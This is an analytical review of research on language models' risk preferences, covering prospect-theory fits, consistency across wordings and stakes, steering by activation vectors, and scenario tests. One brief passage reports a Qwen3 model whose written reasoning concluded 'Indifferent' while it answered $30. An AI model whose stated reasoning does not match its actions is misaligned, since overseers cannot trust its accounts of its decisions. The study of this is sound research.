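The usual experiment offers a model many gambles with different prizes and chances of winning. Researchers record its choices or its certainty equivalents, then fit a value function, a weighting function and a noise term together. For a choice between a sure amount S and a chance p of winning G, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, use the formula

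P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[τ × (w(p) × G^ρ − S^ρ) + b]))

The exponent ρ sets the curve of the value function. A higher τ makes choices less random, and b is a general leaning towards or away from gambling, whatever the numbers. The weighting function comes from Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−β × (−ln p)^α)

When α and β are both 1, the weights equal the stated probabilities. An α below 1 raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, which is the usual human pattern, and an α above 1 does the reverse. A larger β lowers every weight.

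| α | β | 5% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

The difficulty of telling curved values from distorted weights takes a simple form here. An agent that is indifferent between S and the gamble has S^ρ = w(p) × G^ρ, and therefore

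S = G × exp(−(β/ρ) × (−ln p)^α)

The certainty equivalent of a one-prize gamble depends on β and ρ only through their ratio, so it can't separate the two. With α at 1 and both β and ρ at 0.5, an agent would report the expected value of every such gamble, as a risk-neutral agent would. But it would value an even chance of 100 or 20 tokens at about 70, while a risk-neutral agent would value it at 60. Choices between a sure amount and a one-prize gamble can separate β from ρ only by relying on the form assumed for the noise.

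### Four axioms and an instruction to maximise money

Before estimating any weights, Tak and colleagues tested several small open models on the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms:

- Completeness: the model must pick the same option when the two options swap places. An answer such as "undecidable" counts as a failure.
- Transitivity: its answers to all three pairs from a set of three options must not form a cycle. Some sets are moral, such as lying to save a life, staying silent, or telling a truth that leads to a death.
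- Continuity: the model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, its preference should switch only once.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third lottery must not reverse its choice.

Models that reasoned before answering complied more often than those that did not, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues concluded that non-reasoning models answer too inconsistently for utility estimates to mean much. Their main estimates come from Qwen3 4B with reasoning on.

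In the continuity and independence questions, the model was told that its goal was to maximise its monetary gain. Passing them therefore shows that a model can follow this instruction and do the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence about what the model would choose without the instruction.

An agent with distorted weights could also pass. The published independence example offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Any agent that prefers more money takes the first option, even one that makes the Allais choices. In the continuity test, a risk-neutral agent switches when the chance of $30 passes 50%, whereas the agent with β and ρ at 0.5 switches at about 32%. Both get full marks because they switch once, and the score doesn't include the switching point, which would distinguish them.

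The written reasoning also does not always match the answer. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, one Qwen3 model reasoned that it could not receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but then answered $30.

### A reasoning model that follows expected value

The later gambling questions gave the model no goal, so they are better evidence. They paired sure amounts of $10 to $100 with gambles that had a 30% to 70% chance of winning and an expected value 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. Qwen3 4B switched sharply between the sure amount and the gamble where their expected values were equal. Its fitted weights were close to the stated probabilities, and its value function was nearly a straight line.

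These gambles could have revealed human-like probability weighting at the upper end of the probability range. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, people treat a 70% chance as about 53%. An agent with that weight and a linear value function would refuse every 70% gamble in the set.

Tak and colleagues measured loss aversion by offering models coin tosses with every combination of wins and losses from $5 to $14. They estimated how much the possible win had to grow to make up for each extra dollar of possible loss. For Qwen3 4B with reasoning, the figure was about $1, which means little or no loss aversion. Some models without reasoning behaved in ways that make no sense as preferences, such as accepting a gamble more often as the possible loss grew.

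*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, an older model that did not reason by default but was prompted to think step by step before naming a certainty equivalent. Its answers almost always matched expected value on the 56 gambles from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, including the 5% chances of winning that people overweight. On 56 other gambles that mixed gains and losses, its weighting and loss-aversion parameters were statistically indistinguishable from 1. Earlier research had found that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo underweighted low probabilities and overweighted high ones, the reverse of the human pattern.

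The same paper points out that if every gamble contains only gains or only losses, the loss-aversion coefficient cancels out of the certainty equivalents. A numerical search that starts from the human value of 2.25 may then end near 2.25 because the data don't constrain the coefficient. Measuring a model's loss aversion requires gambles that mix gains with losses.

Qwen3 closely matched expected value only when it had numbers to multiply. Without any emotional prompt, Qwen3 4B's stated buying price for small goods such as mugs and notebooks averaged $7.89, while its selling price was $5.17. An agent that bought and resold at these prices would lose $2.72 per item on average.

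Qwen3 4B also strongly preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with an unknown mix, when drawing red paid the same prize from either urn. This alone doesn't violate expected utility, because the model could assign red a lower probability in the unknown urn. A violation would require the model to also prefer the known urn when black pays the prize instead of red.

### Induced fear

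Tak and colleagues also tried to change the probability weights by inducing emotions. They either prompted the model to pretend to feel an emotion or added a vector to its activations in a direction associated with emotional text.

Under the fear prompt, Qwen3 4B almost never gambled, and the fitted weights were low even for high probabilities. The fear vector had milder effects, mainly lowering the weights on small and moderate probabilities. Anger prompts made the model gamble more, even when the gamble had the lower expected value.

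The extreme shape of the fear curve is less informative than it looks, because many different curves fit an agent that always refuses to gamble. No gamble had an expected value more than 15% above the sure amount, so an agent with a linear value function would refuse them all if it cut every probability by a little over 13%. The fitted value function also became more curved under fear. This may be the same caution measured twice, since changing either β or ρ can produce similar choices.

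The coin tosses are stronger evidence of caution. Under the fear prompt, the model refused all of them, including an even chance of winning $14 or losing $5. Loss aversion can't be estimated when a model refuses every bet, so the line Tak and colleagues plot for this case is a placeholder, with a slope just above the highest win-to-loss ratio offered.

These distortions are not framing effects, because a request to act frightened is not an equivalent description of the same problem. In one example, Qwen3 begins its reasoning by noting that the user wants it to pretend to be a frightened human, then works out what such a person would choose. The fear vector alters the model without changing the question. With both methods, the fitted weights depend on conditions outside the gamble, so an estimate made under a neutral prompt may not apply to a model playing a character.

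Personality prompts have the same kind of effect. GPT-4o took more risks for gains when its prompt described a person more open to experience, while GPT-4 Turbo showed the opposite trend overall.

### Models that may not calculate

Wang and colleagues found much less orderly behaviour in seven models. They switched off reasoning in the open models, and let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but forbade them to calculate expected values. Each model chose between a safer and a riskier option in 35 pairs, 256 times per pair. They used the 1992 weighting function, whose parameter γ is below 1 for most people. A γ far above 1 lowers nearly every weight, especially the weights on small probabilities.

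| Model | Value exponent | Loss aversion | γ | Average error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
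| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The average error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual share of K choices. The pseudo-R² measures how much better the formula predicts than a coin toss. Wang and colleagues count a fit as unreliable if the error exceeds 0.20 or the pseudo-R² is below 0.10. By this standard, the prospect theory fits for Llama and Qwen 2.5 14B are unreliable.

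The parameters of the other five models are also hard to interpret. The loss-aversion estimates rest on only seven of the 35 pairs. The values 0.01 and 4.00 recur so often in the study that they appear to be the limits of the parameter search. Randomness in a model's choices can also produce a low pseudo-R², even when the formula is right. If a model chose K 70% of the time on every pair and the formula predicted exactly 70%, the pseudo-R² would be only about 0.12.

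The formula also has no equivalent of τ, so the value exponent reflects randomness as well as curvature. In one pair, K pays $40 with a 30% chance and $10 otherwise, while U pays $68 with a 10% chance and $5 otherwise. For a risk-neutral agent with accurate weights, the formula predicts K more than 99.9% of the time. If the same agent were noisy and picked K only 78% of the time, the formula would match that rate with an exponent of 0.5. The exponents of 0.4 to 0.6 for all seven models may therefore partly measure noise, although Wang and colleagues interpret them as risk aversion.

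With GPT-5 Mini's estimates, the formula predicts that the model will choose K in this pair 70% of the time. If U's top prize rises from $68 to $1,700, the expected value of U becomes $174.50, compared with $19 for K, yet the formula still predicts K 69% of the time. GPT-5 Mini may nearly ignore a 10% chance when it isn't allowed to calculate. It may also favor the letter K, which was always the label of the safer option. The formula has no term for letter preference, so a preference for K would distort the estimated weights or values.

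### Words in place of numbers

Wang and colleagues then replaced the stated odds with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "almost certain". To estimate the probability a model attached to each phrase, they had it choose between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described only by the phrase. They used the stated chance at which the model chose each option half the time as the phrase's probability.

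Some of the results are hard to accept as what the models take the phrases to mean. GPT-5 Mini's figure for "possible" was 4%, compared with 60% for people in an earlier study. It usually preferred a stated 5% chance, the lowest on offer, to a "possible" win. Qwen 2.5 7B's figure for "likely" was 5%, lower than its 19% for "highly unlikely". The switching points probably reflect both the phrase's meaning and a dislike of unstated odds, like the one Qwen3 4B showed with the urns.

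When phrases replaced the numerical probabilities in the 35 pairs, the fitted value exponents of most models changed little, but their loss aversion and probability weighting changed more. Wang and colleagues treat this as a failure of invariance because they consider the phrases equivalent to the numbers, but the match was often poor. For Qwen 2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10% and "almost certain" replaced 90%. When rescaled to add up to 100%, the two phrases stood for 32% and 68%, so the gamble was different.

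The numbers match well only for the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5. For the 7B version, the match depends on reading "somewhat likely" as 9%. The phrases for the 14B version are more natural, and when they replaced the odds in both options, γ rose from 0.90 to 1.74 and loss aversion from 1.91 to 2.53. The average error of the fit fell from 0.26 to 0.16, so prospect theory described the model's choices better when the odds were given in words than in numbers. Since the original fit was unreliable, the changes in its parameters may not reflect a change in the model's preferences.

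The study shows that weights estimated from numerical odds poorly predict these models' choices when the odds are verbal. It is weaker evidence that their choices change between equivalent descriptions, because nobody has shown that the verbal and numerical descriptions were equivalent.

### A map of Gemma's preferences

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, estimated a model's preferences without choosing a formula in advance. They gave Google's Gemma 2 9B pairs of gambles with randomly drawn odds of paying $0, $50 or $100. The gamble Gemma chose stayed for the next round, and a new random one replaced the other. Over 3,000 rounds, gambles that Gemma preferred more strongly stayed longer, so the number of rounds each kind of gamble stayed maps Gemma's preferences.

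The map shows whether expected utility could describe the agent's choices. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $50 a utility of 0.6 and $100 a utility of 1. A gamble's expected utility is then its chance of $100 plus 0.6 times its chance of $50. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore trade 10 percentage points of its chance of $50 for 6 more points of its chance of $100, whatever the starting odds, so its lines of equal preference on the map are straight and parallel. Under cumulative prospect theory, this exchange rate changes across the map, so the lines curve and spread out.

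Zhu and colleagues concluded that Gemma's map resembles neither pattern. But they compared the maps by eye and used only one set of parameters for prospect theory, so other parameters might fit better. Gemma's map also depends on smoothing noisy choices. The way of asking clearly affected the result, because the maximum prices Gemma said it would pay for the same gambles gave a much coarser map than its choices did.

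The researchers also used the maps to change Gemma's behaviour. They recorded its activations as it read each gamble, found a direction in them that predicted preference, and added or subtracted this direction while Gemma made new choices. Depending on the sign, this made Gemma take more risks or become more cautious, for both gains and losses.

The direction also changed Gemma's ratings of how risky 150 real activities were, from betting on horses to bungee jumping, which suggests that the direction carries some general information about risk. The gamble is option A in the published example of a steered choice, so part of the effect on choices could be a push towards the letter A unless the labels were swapped. Even if the effect is entirely about risk, changing a preference by steering doesn't show that the preference was stable beforehand.

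### Well-known questions

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, report a trend that seems to contradict the results for GPT-4o and Qwen3. They put sixteen questions from psychology to twelve models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier, 100 times each. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the six questions about preferences and more rational answers to the ten about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the preference questions, and Claude 2 did so for one.

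Probability weighting was the exception. All four leading models gave some answers to that question that Bini and colleagues classed as neither rational nor human-like. Answers in that class can still be coherent. On another question, the researchers put taking the gamble in both of two equivalent problems in the same class, although a risk-seeking expected-utility agent would do this.

They also tried to correct the biases by telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility. This made the models' answers only modestly more rational, and adding useful information to the instruction did not help. The instruction had much less effect on these models than reasoning had on Qwen3, although the questions and models were different.

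### Why the estimates disagree

Reasoning is the best-supported explanation, because Tak and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on and off. The model's choices followed expected value closely with reasoning on, but often barely responded to it with reasoning off.

Model size explains less of the difference between models. Qwen3 4B is smaller than all five open models that Wang and colleagues tested, yet its choices were far more orderly. Among their three Qwen 2.5 models, the choices of the middle-sized one fitted prospect theory worst.

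Different instructions explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4o was told to think step by step, which invites a calculation, while GPT-5 Mini was told not to calculate. The first condition better shows how a model behaves when it has time to work through a decision, and the second may be closer to how a model treats risks that it doesn't stop to calculate.

The results probably also depend on how familiar the wording is. The questions that Bini and colleagues used appear in many textbooks along with the usual human answers, so a larger model may reproduce those answers from its training data. It is less able to do this for gambles with arbitrary amounts.

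### A different rule or no rule

When prospect theory fits a language model's choices badly, the model may be following a different stable rule. For example, an agent that always picks the option whose worst outcome is better has a complete and transitive ranking. It would choose K in every pair of the first two sets that Wang and colleagues used, where all the payoffs are gains. Prospect theory could fit these choices only with very low weights on the larger prizes, and someone who took those weights literally would misunderstand how the agent chooses.

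Repeated answers can help show whether a model that doesn't fit prospect theory follows a different rule or no rule. With 256 independent answers to a question, chance moves the observed share of K choices by only about 3 percentage points. Prospect theory's predictions differed from Llama 3.1 8B's observed shares by 33 points on average, so sampling error can't explain the poor fit. The answers weren't fully independent, because the prompts included some earlier choices, but Llama's choices probably follow a pattern that prospect theory doesn't capture.

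That pattern may not reflect attitudes to risk. If swapping the labels made it disappear, it would be a rule for choosing between letters. If it survived new labels and wordings and also predicted choices between new gambles, it would be good evidence of a stable ranking, even if no familiar formula described it. Gemma could be tested the same way, by building a second map from new choices with new wording and checking whether it matched the first.

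### Small probabilities and newer models

The newest commercial models in these studies are GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the leading models of 2026. The fitted curves also provide little evidence about rare events, because Tak and colleagues described gambles with probabilities of 30% to 70%, and the lowest probability in Wang and colleagues' 35 pairs was 10%.

Extrapolating a fitted curve beyond the tested probabilities is risky because the result depends on the formula. The 1992 function with γ at 0.61 and the Prelec function with α at 0.65 and β at 1 both give a 5% chance a weight of about 13%. For a one-in-a-thousand chance, however, the weights are 1.4% and 3.0%, respectively. An agent with linear utility for money would therefore pay about twice as much to insure against a loss that rare if it followed the Prelec function.

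## Risk attitudes across wordings, stakes and domains

Measuring an agent's certainty equivalent for a single gamble requires no assumptions about its value or weighting function. Researchers can therefore test directly whether it changes with the wording, stakes or setting. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Clatterbuck and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities did this with leading models of 2026. Most give very consistent answers to a simple gamble, but several become more cautious when the stakes rise or when they choose for a person.

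### Reading off a certainty equivalent

The basic question offers a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens. The researchers vary the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one and ask each version 50 times. They then fit an S-shaped curve to how often the agent chooses the sure tokens. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

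Suppose a model takes the sure tokens over the gamble in 5 of 50 answers when the sure amount is 7, in 25 when it is 8 and in 45 when it is 9. Its certainty equivalent is 8, the amount it takes half the time. Its *risk premium* is the 2 tokens of expected value it gives up to avoid the gamble.

Most leading models instead switch abruptly. A typical one always gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and always takes the sure amount when it is 10, so its curve crosses 50% at about 9.5. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure tokens when the options tie at 10 would get the same score, and Clatterbuck and colleagues count that score as perfect neutrality.

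But any agent whose true certainty equivalent lies between 9 and 10 would get the same score. For example, an agent that uses true probabilities and a value exponent of 0.88, the median Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people, values the gamble at 9.1 tokens, so the test can't distinguish it from a risk-neutral agent.

### Newer models give steadier answers

Answers changed across fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. The change was less steady among smaller models, and the certainty equivalent for the smallest fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in the GPT-5.4 generation. By GPT-5.6, models of all sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality. Answers also became more consistent across repeats and versions of the question, with a few exceptions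 among the smaller models.

Clatterbuck and colleagues tested four leading models on a much larger set of variations. They rewrote the question in 37 ways, for example by turning "50%" into "5 in 10 times", putting the options in a table, or using the style of a contract or a detective novel. About 30 more versions added a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday". The first row below shows the spread of the certainty equivalent across repeats. The other rows show the largest gap between versions, so a lower number means a steadier model. Figures are in tokens, rounded to two decimal places.

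| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeats) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Rewordings | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Added sentences | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Option order | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Amounts shown together or separately | 1.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

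Opus 5 varies far more than the other three on every measure. (One sentence in the paper calls it the more stable model, but the numbers show the opposite.)

The zeros are partly due to the one-token steps between the sure amounts offered. If a new wording moved a model's true certainty equivalent from 9.1 to 9.8, the model would still gamble when offered 9 and take the sure amount at 10, so the measured change would be zero. The rows for rewordings and added sentences also leave out the 20% of versions that varied most, so a model could react strongly to seven of the 37 rewordings and still score zero.

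Opus 5's scores also need careful interpretation, because a few of the variations change what is at stake. One adds a sentence saying that the model's tokens convert to compute credits, and another adds one saying that they have no use. An agent with a settled utility function might choose differently in response to these. But swapping the two options changes nothing of substance, and it still moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by almost a whole token.

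### From ten dollars to ten million

The researchers switched from tokens to dollars to test the effect of stakes. Each gamble paid either 50% or 150% of its expected value, with equal probability, and the expected values ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows the approximate risk premium as a share of expected value.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |
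| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

At the top of the range the gamble pays $5 million or $15 million. Sonnet 5 would swap it for a sure $7.6 million.

This pattern is compatible with a single utility function for money, though Clatterbuck and colleagues describe it as inconsistency. An agent whose utility is the square root of its winnings would give up as much as 6.7% of expected value to avoid the risk in each of these gambles, and one with logarithmic utility would give up as much as 13.4%, whatever the stakes. Opus 5 is slightly less cautious than the square-root agent at $10 and slightly more cautious than the logarithmic one at $10 million. A utility function that leads an agent to give up a larger share of expected value as the amounts grow would fit both results.

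Someone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol with $10 gambles would conclude that it was risk-neutral and would wrongly predict its choices when it managed a large fund.

### Choosing for a person or another AI

In another experiment, nine models chose between tokens and gambles for themselves, for a human, or for another AI. When choosing for someone else, they had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. These are the certainty equivalents of the five models that treated the recipients differently, along with GPT-5.6 Sol.

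| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

All five were most cautious when the recipient was a human. This is reasonable if they believe people dislike risk. It doesn't make their preferences unstable, because predicting another person's choice is a different task from making one's own. GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B did not reliably distinguish between recipients.

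The researchers then made the final number of tokens determine how many extra GPU cores an AI received, or how strongly its developers would steer its future answers towards helpful and aligned behaviour. For a human, each token was worth $10. Of the 42 comparisons that met the study's quality checks, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards the sure tokens. Most shifts were smaller than one token. When choosing for itself, Opus 5 accepted about half a token less with GPU cores at stake, and about one token less with steering at stake. Money for a human moved Gemini by 0.67 tokens but had no reliable effect on Opus 5, which was already cautious when choosing for people. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of the consequences.

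Greater caution here could simply reflect expected diminishing returns, since the prompts gave no exchange rate between tokens and GPU cores or steering. A model that treats the tenth extra core as less useful than the first should avoid gambling with cores, just as the square-root agent avoids gambling with tokens.

### Pension funds and AI autonomy

The study also includes thirteen realistic scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about an AI's own situation. In one, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a fund that returns a steady 7% a year for ten years and one that returns either 12% or 2%. To separate the effect of the story from that of the numbers, Clatterbuck and colleagues compared each result with the same model's choices between gambles of similar size and spread with no story attached.

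The story made Opus 5 more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, only the pension fund scenario had a clear effect, and it also made them more cautious. In their written answers, models that chose the steady fund often mentioned the manager's legal duty to the teachers or the harm a shortfall would do.

Some of this caution reflects how a model values the payoff rather than how it feels about risk. In the autonomy scenario, an AI chooses between making a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review and taking a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. In one answer, Opus 5 chose a sure 14 over the gamble, which averages 45, and explained, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." Gemini worked out the average of 45 and chose the gamble even over a sure 34. A risk premium is meaningful only if the AI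 prefers more of the good to less. If Opus 5 would rather have less autonomy, it can prefer a sure 14 to the gamble without disliking risk.

Other scenarios contain less risk than they seem to. In the medical scenario, a new treatment gives half of patients 15 more years of life and the other half 2, while the old treatment gives an average of 8.5. Each patient faces a gamble, but a policymaker responsible for thousands of patients can be almost certain of the total years gained. A risk-averse policymaker who cared only about that total could be indifferent between the treatments.

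Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, has no scores because a safety filter blocked too many of its answers. In the autonomy scenario, the filter blocked 89% of answers when the question described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. These missing answers leave the preference relation incomplete, and they show that the order of the options can affect whether a system answers at all.

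### Why the answers became steadier

Clatterbuck and colleagues attribute the steadiness to models increasingly calculating expected values and choosing the option with the higher one, which would also make them risk-neutral.

The older GPT models provide some support. They were closer to risk-neutral when they could explain their reasoning before answering, and when they saw all eleven sure amounts at once. Both conditions make the calculation easier. But the second result may have another explanation. The amounts ran from 5 to 15, so a model that simply switched at the middle of the list, 10, would look risk-neutral without calculating anything.

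Two AI judges also coded the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value, along with a sample of choices that followed it. Most older models had also calculated the expected value, and rarely got it wrong, but they were more likely than newer models to choose based on the story instead. Among choices that followed expected value, the share whose reasoning never discussed the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. So the newer models may have become more likely to act on the calculation, rather than better at it. This assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the models actually chose, which is uncertain.

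Rules other than expected value can also produce steady answers. In three scenarios where a low result triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank, models avoided the gamble, and rewording moved the certainty equivalent by only 1% to 6% of the distance between the two payoffs. The shift was 15% to 24% in three similar scenarios where the low result was just a smaller quantity. Clatterbuck and colleagues tentatively conclude that answers are steady when a scenario lets the model commit to a single rule. Such a rule can still fit expected utility, because a model whose utility drops sharply at the result that triggers the disaster would maximise expected utility by giving up almost any amount to avoid it.

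### Consistency from a number in the prompt

The dollar questions state the gamble's expected value, so a model could appear risk-neutral at every stake by comparing the sure amount with that figure, without considering the payoffs or how much the money is worth. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick made choices that fit this rule. An experimenter could test for it by stating a false expected value, such as $12 for a gamble worth $10. If the model's switching point moved to $12, its consistency would come from the figure in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol and the other leading models must have used more than the stated figure, since they departed from it at high stakes.

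The basic token question doesn't state the expected value, but a model can easily calculate it. By the standard of the representation theorems, a model that always chooses by expected value has a utility function. It is harder to say what that function measures, because a habit of averaging whatever numbers appear in the prompt gives a utility that is linear in tokens in one question, in years in another and in percentage points in a third.

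These functions can conflict. At 7% a year, $1 grows to $1.97 in ten years. An even chance of earning 12% or 2% a year for all ten years also averages 7%, but the final balance averages $2.16. A steady fund would have to pay about 8% a year to match that. Suppose the steady fund pays 7.5%. An agent that averages annual rates will choose it, because 7.5 is more than 7. If the question gives final balances instead, the same agent will average those and choose the gamble, because $2.16 is more than $2.06. Calculating expected value protects against this kind of reversal only if the units in the two wordings are linearly related, as dollars and cents are.

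Consistent answers to the token question are therefore good evidence that the model has a reliable procedure for simple gambles, but weaker evidence that it has a utility function it would apply to questions without convenient numbers.

### What even odds can't reveal

Every gamble in the study has a 50% chance of each outcome, so the results can't show whether a model distorts probabilities in general. An agent that treated a 5% chance as 13% but a 50% chance as 50% could look risk-neutral. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge this and note that rare, extreme outcomes may matter most for safety.

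If a model gave a 50% chance a weight other than one half, this would affect the results, but we couldn't identify the distortion from them. An agent that treats a 50% chance as 0.42 and values tokens in proportion to their number has a certainty equivalent of 8.4 tokens for the basic gamble. So does an agent that uses the true probability and a value exponent of 0.8. Varying the stakes helps a little, because the first agent would value every even-odds gamble at 42% of the way from the lower payoff to the higher one. A fixed weight therefore can't explain by itself why a model becomes more cautious as the stakes rise.

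### The order of models across three tasks

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models that are more cautious in one task are also more cautious in another. Six models steered a simulated drone through wind, judged how urgently patients needed treatment, and invested in assets of varying riskiness. In each task, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its decision into one of five categories from cautious to aggressive. They then estimated how aggressive each model was on average across all levels of danger.

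Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 Max, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive of the six models with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Leaving out Grok 4 after seeing the results can make the pattern look stronger than it is, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. If the orders were random, the chance that some five of the six models would rank in the same order in all three tasks is at most 1 in 2,400.

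Differences in how models use the danger scale could also produce the same order in every task, even if the models had the same attitude to risk. Suppose two models always act alike, but one rates every situation 20 points lower. When Sun and colleagues compare the two at the same rating, the low rater is in a more dangerous situation and acts more cautiously, so it appears more risk-averse. The drone ratings are especially hard to interpret because the models gave them after the flight.

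Even if the order of the models reflects their risk attitudes, a stable order is weaker than each model having a single utility function, because every model could become much more cautious with patients than with money without changing the order. Sun and colleagues found that the level of danger at which a model changed its decision varied between tasks.

### Risk aversion in every portfolio choice

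Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all twelve models that they tested on portfolios. They fitted the formula

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a positive β means risk aversion. This is the expected value of the utility function u(x) = x − βx², so the formula has the expected-utility form. The estimates of β ran from about 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

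That difference can change an agent's choice between, for example, a portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 30%. An agent with a β above 0.0066 prefers the first, so the formula predicts that Ministral will take the safer portfolio and Qwen the riskier one.

The strength of these preferences was less stable than their direction. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others should leave the odds between those two unchanged, but no model fully met this condition. The odds changed by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 31B, which scored lowest, and about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored highest. This ranking partly reflects how noisy the models are. Llama's odds respond so weakly to returns that its small shift is equivalent to about 4 percentage points of return, compared with less than 2 for Gemma. These conversions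 from average scores are rough, but they suggest that Llama wasn't more consistent than Gemma.

The portfolio questions give the expected return, so the models didn't need to calculate it. The questions also give the standard deviation, which finance texts usually treat as something to avoid. The token gambles don't include a standard deviation. A model that tends to use whatever figures are in the question could therefore follow expected value in the token gambles but penalise risk in the portfolio questions. The models given the portfolio questions also had to answer immediately, and many were older than those Clatterbuck and colleagues tested.

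### A game with infinite expected value

Behaviour changes most clearly in the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, because the prize doubles whenever its probability halves, so the expected value is infinite. People still offer only small amounts to play.

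*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a coin-toss game. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them gave a finite bid, and the median was $10. Limiting the game to 20 tosses reduces its expected value to $21, and 26 of the 28 models then bid that amount.

Diminishing returns can explain a low bid for the original game but not a higher bid for the limited one. An agent with square-root utility values the original at $5.83 and the limited game at $5.82. The values are so close because prizes beyond 20 tosses are very unlikely. The limited game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, so no agent that prefers more money should value it more highly. Yet at least 12 of the 28 models must have bid $10 or less for the original and $21 for the limited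 version. No single utility function that always increases with money fits both bids, even if the agent also distorts probabilities.

A plausible explanation is that the models give the expected value when it is finite and otherwise repeat the modest bids found in discussions of this puzzle. When Huang and colleagues told models that they had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price, about half bid $100 per game, the most they could afford. Asking models to imagine that they were human left most bids unchanged.

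### How one model can look both neutral and cautious

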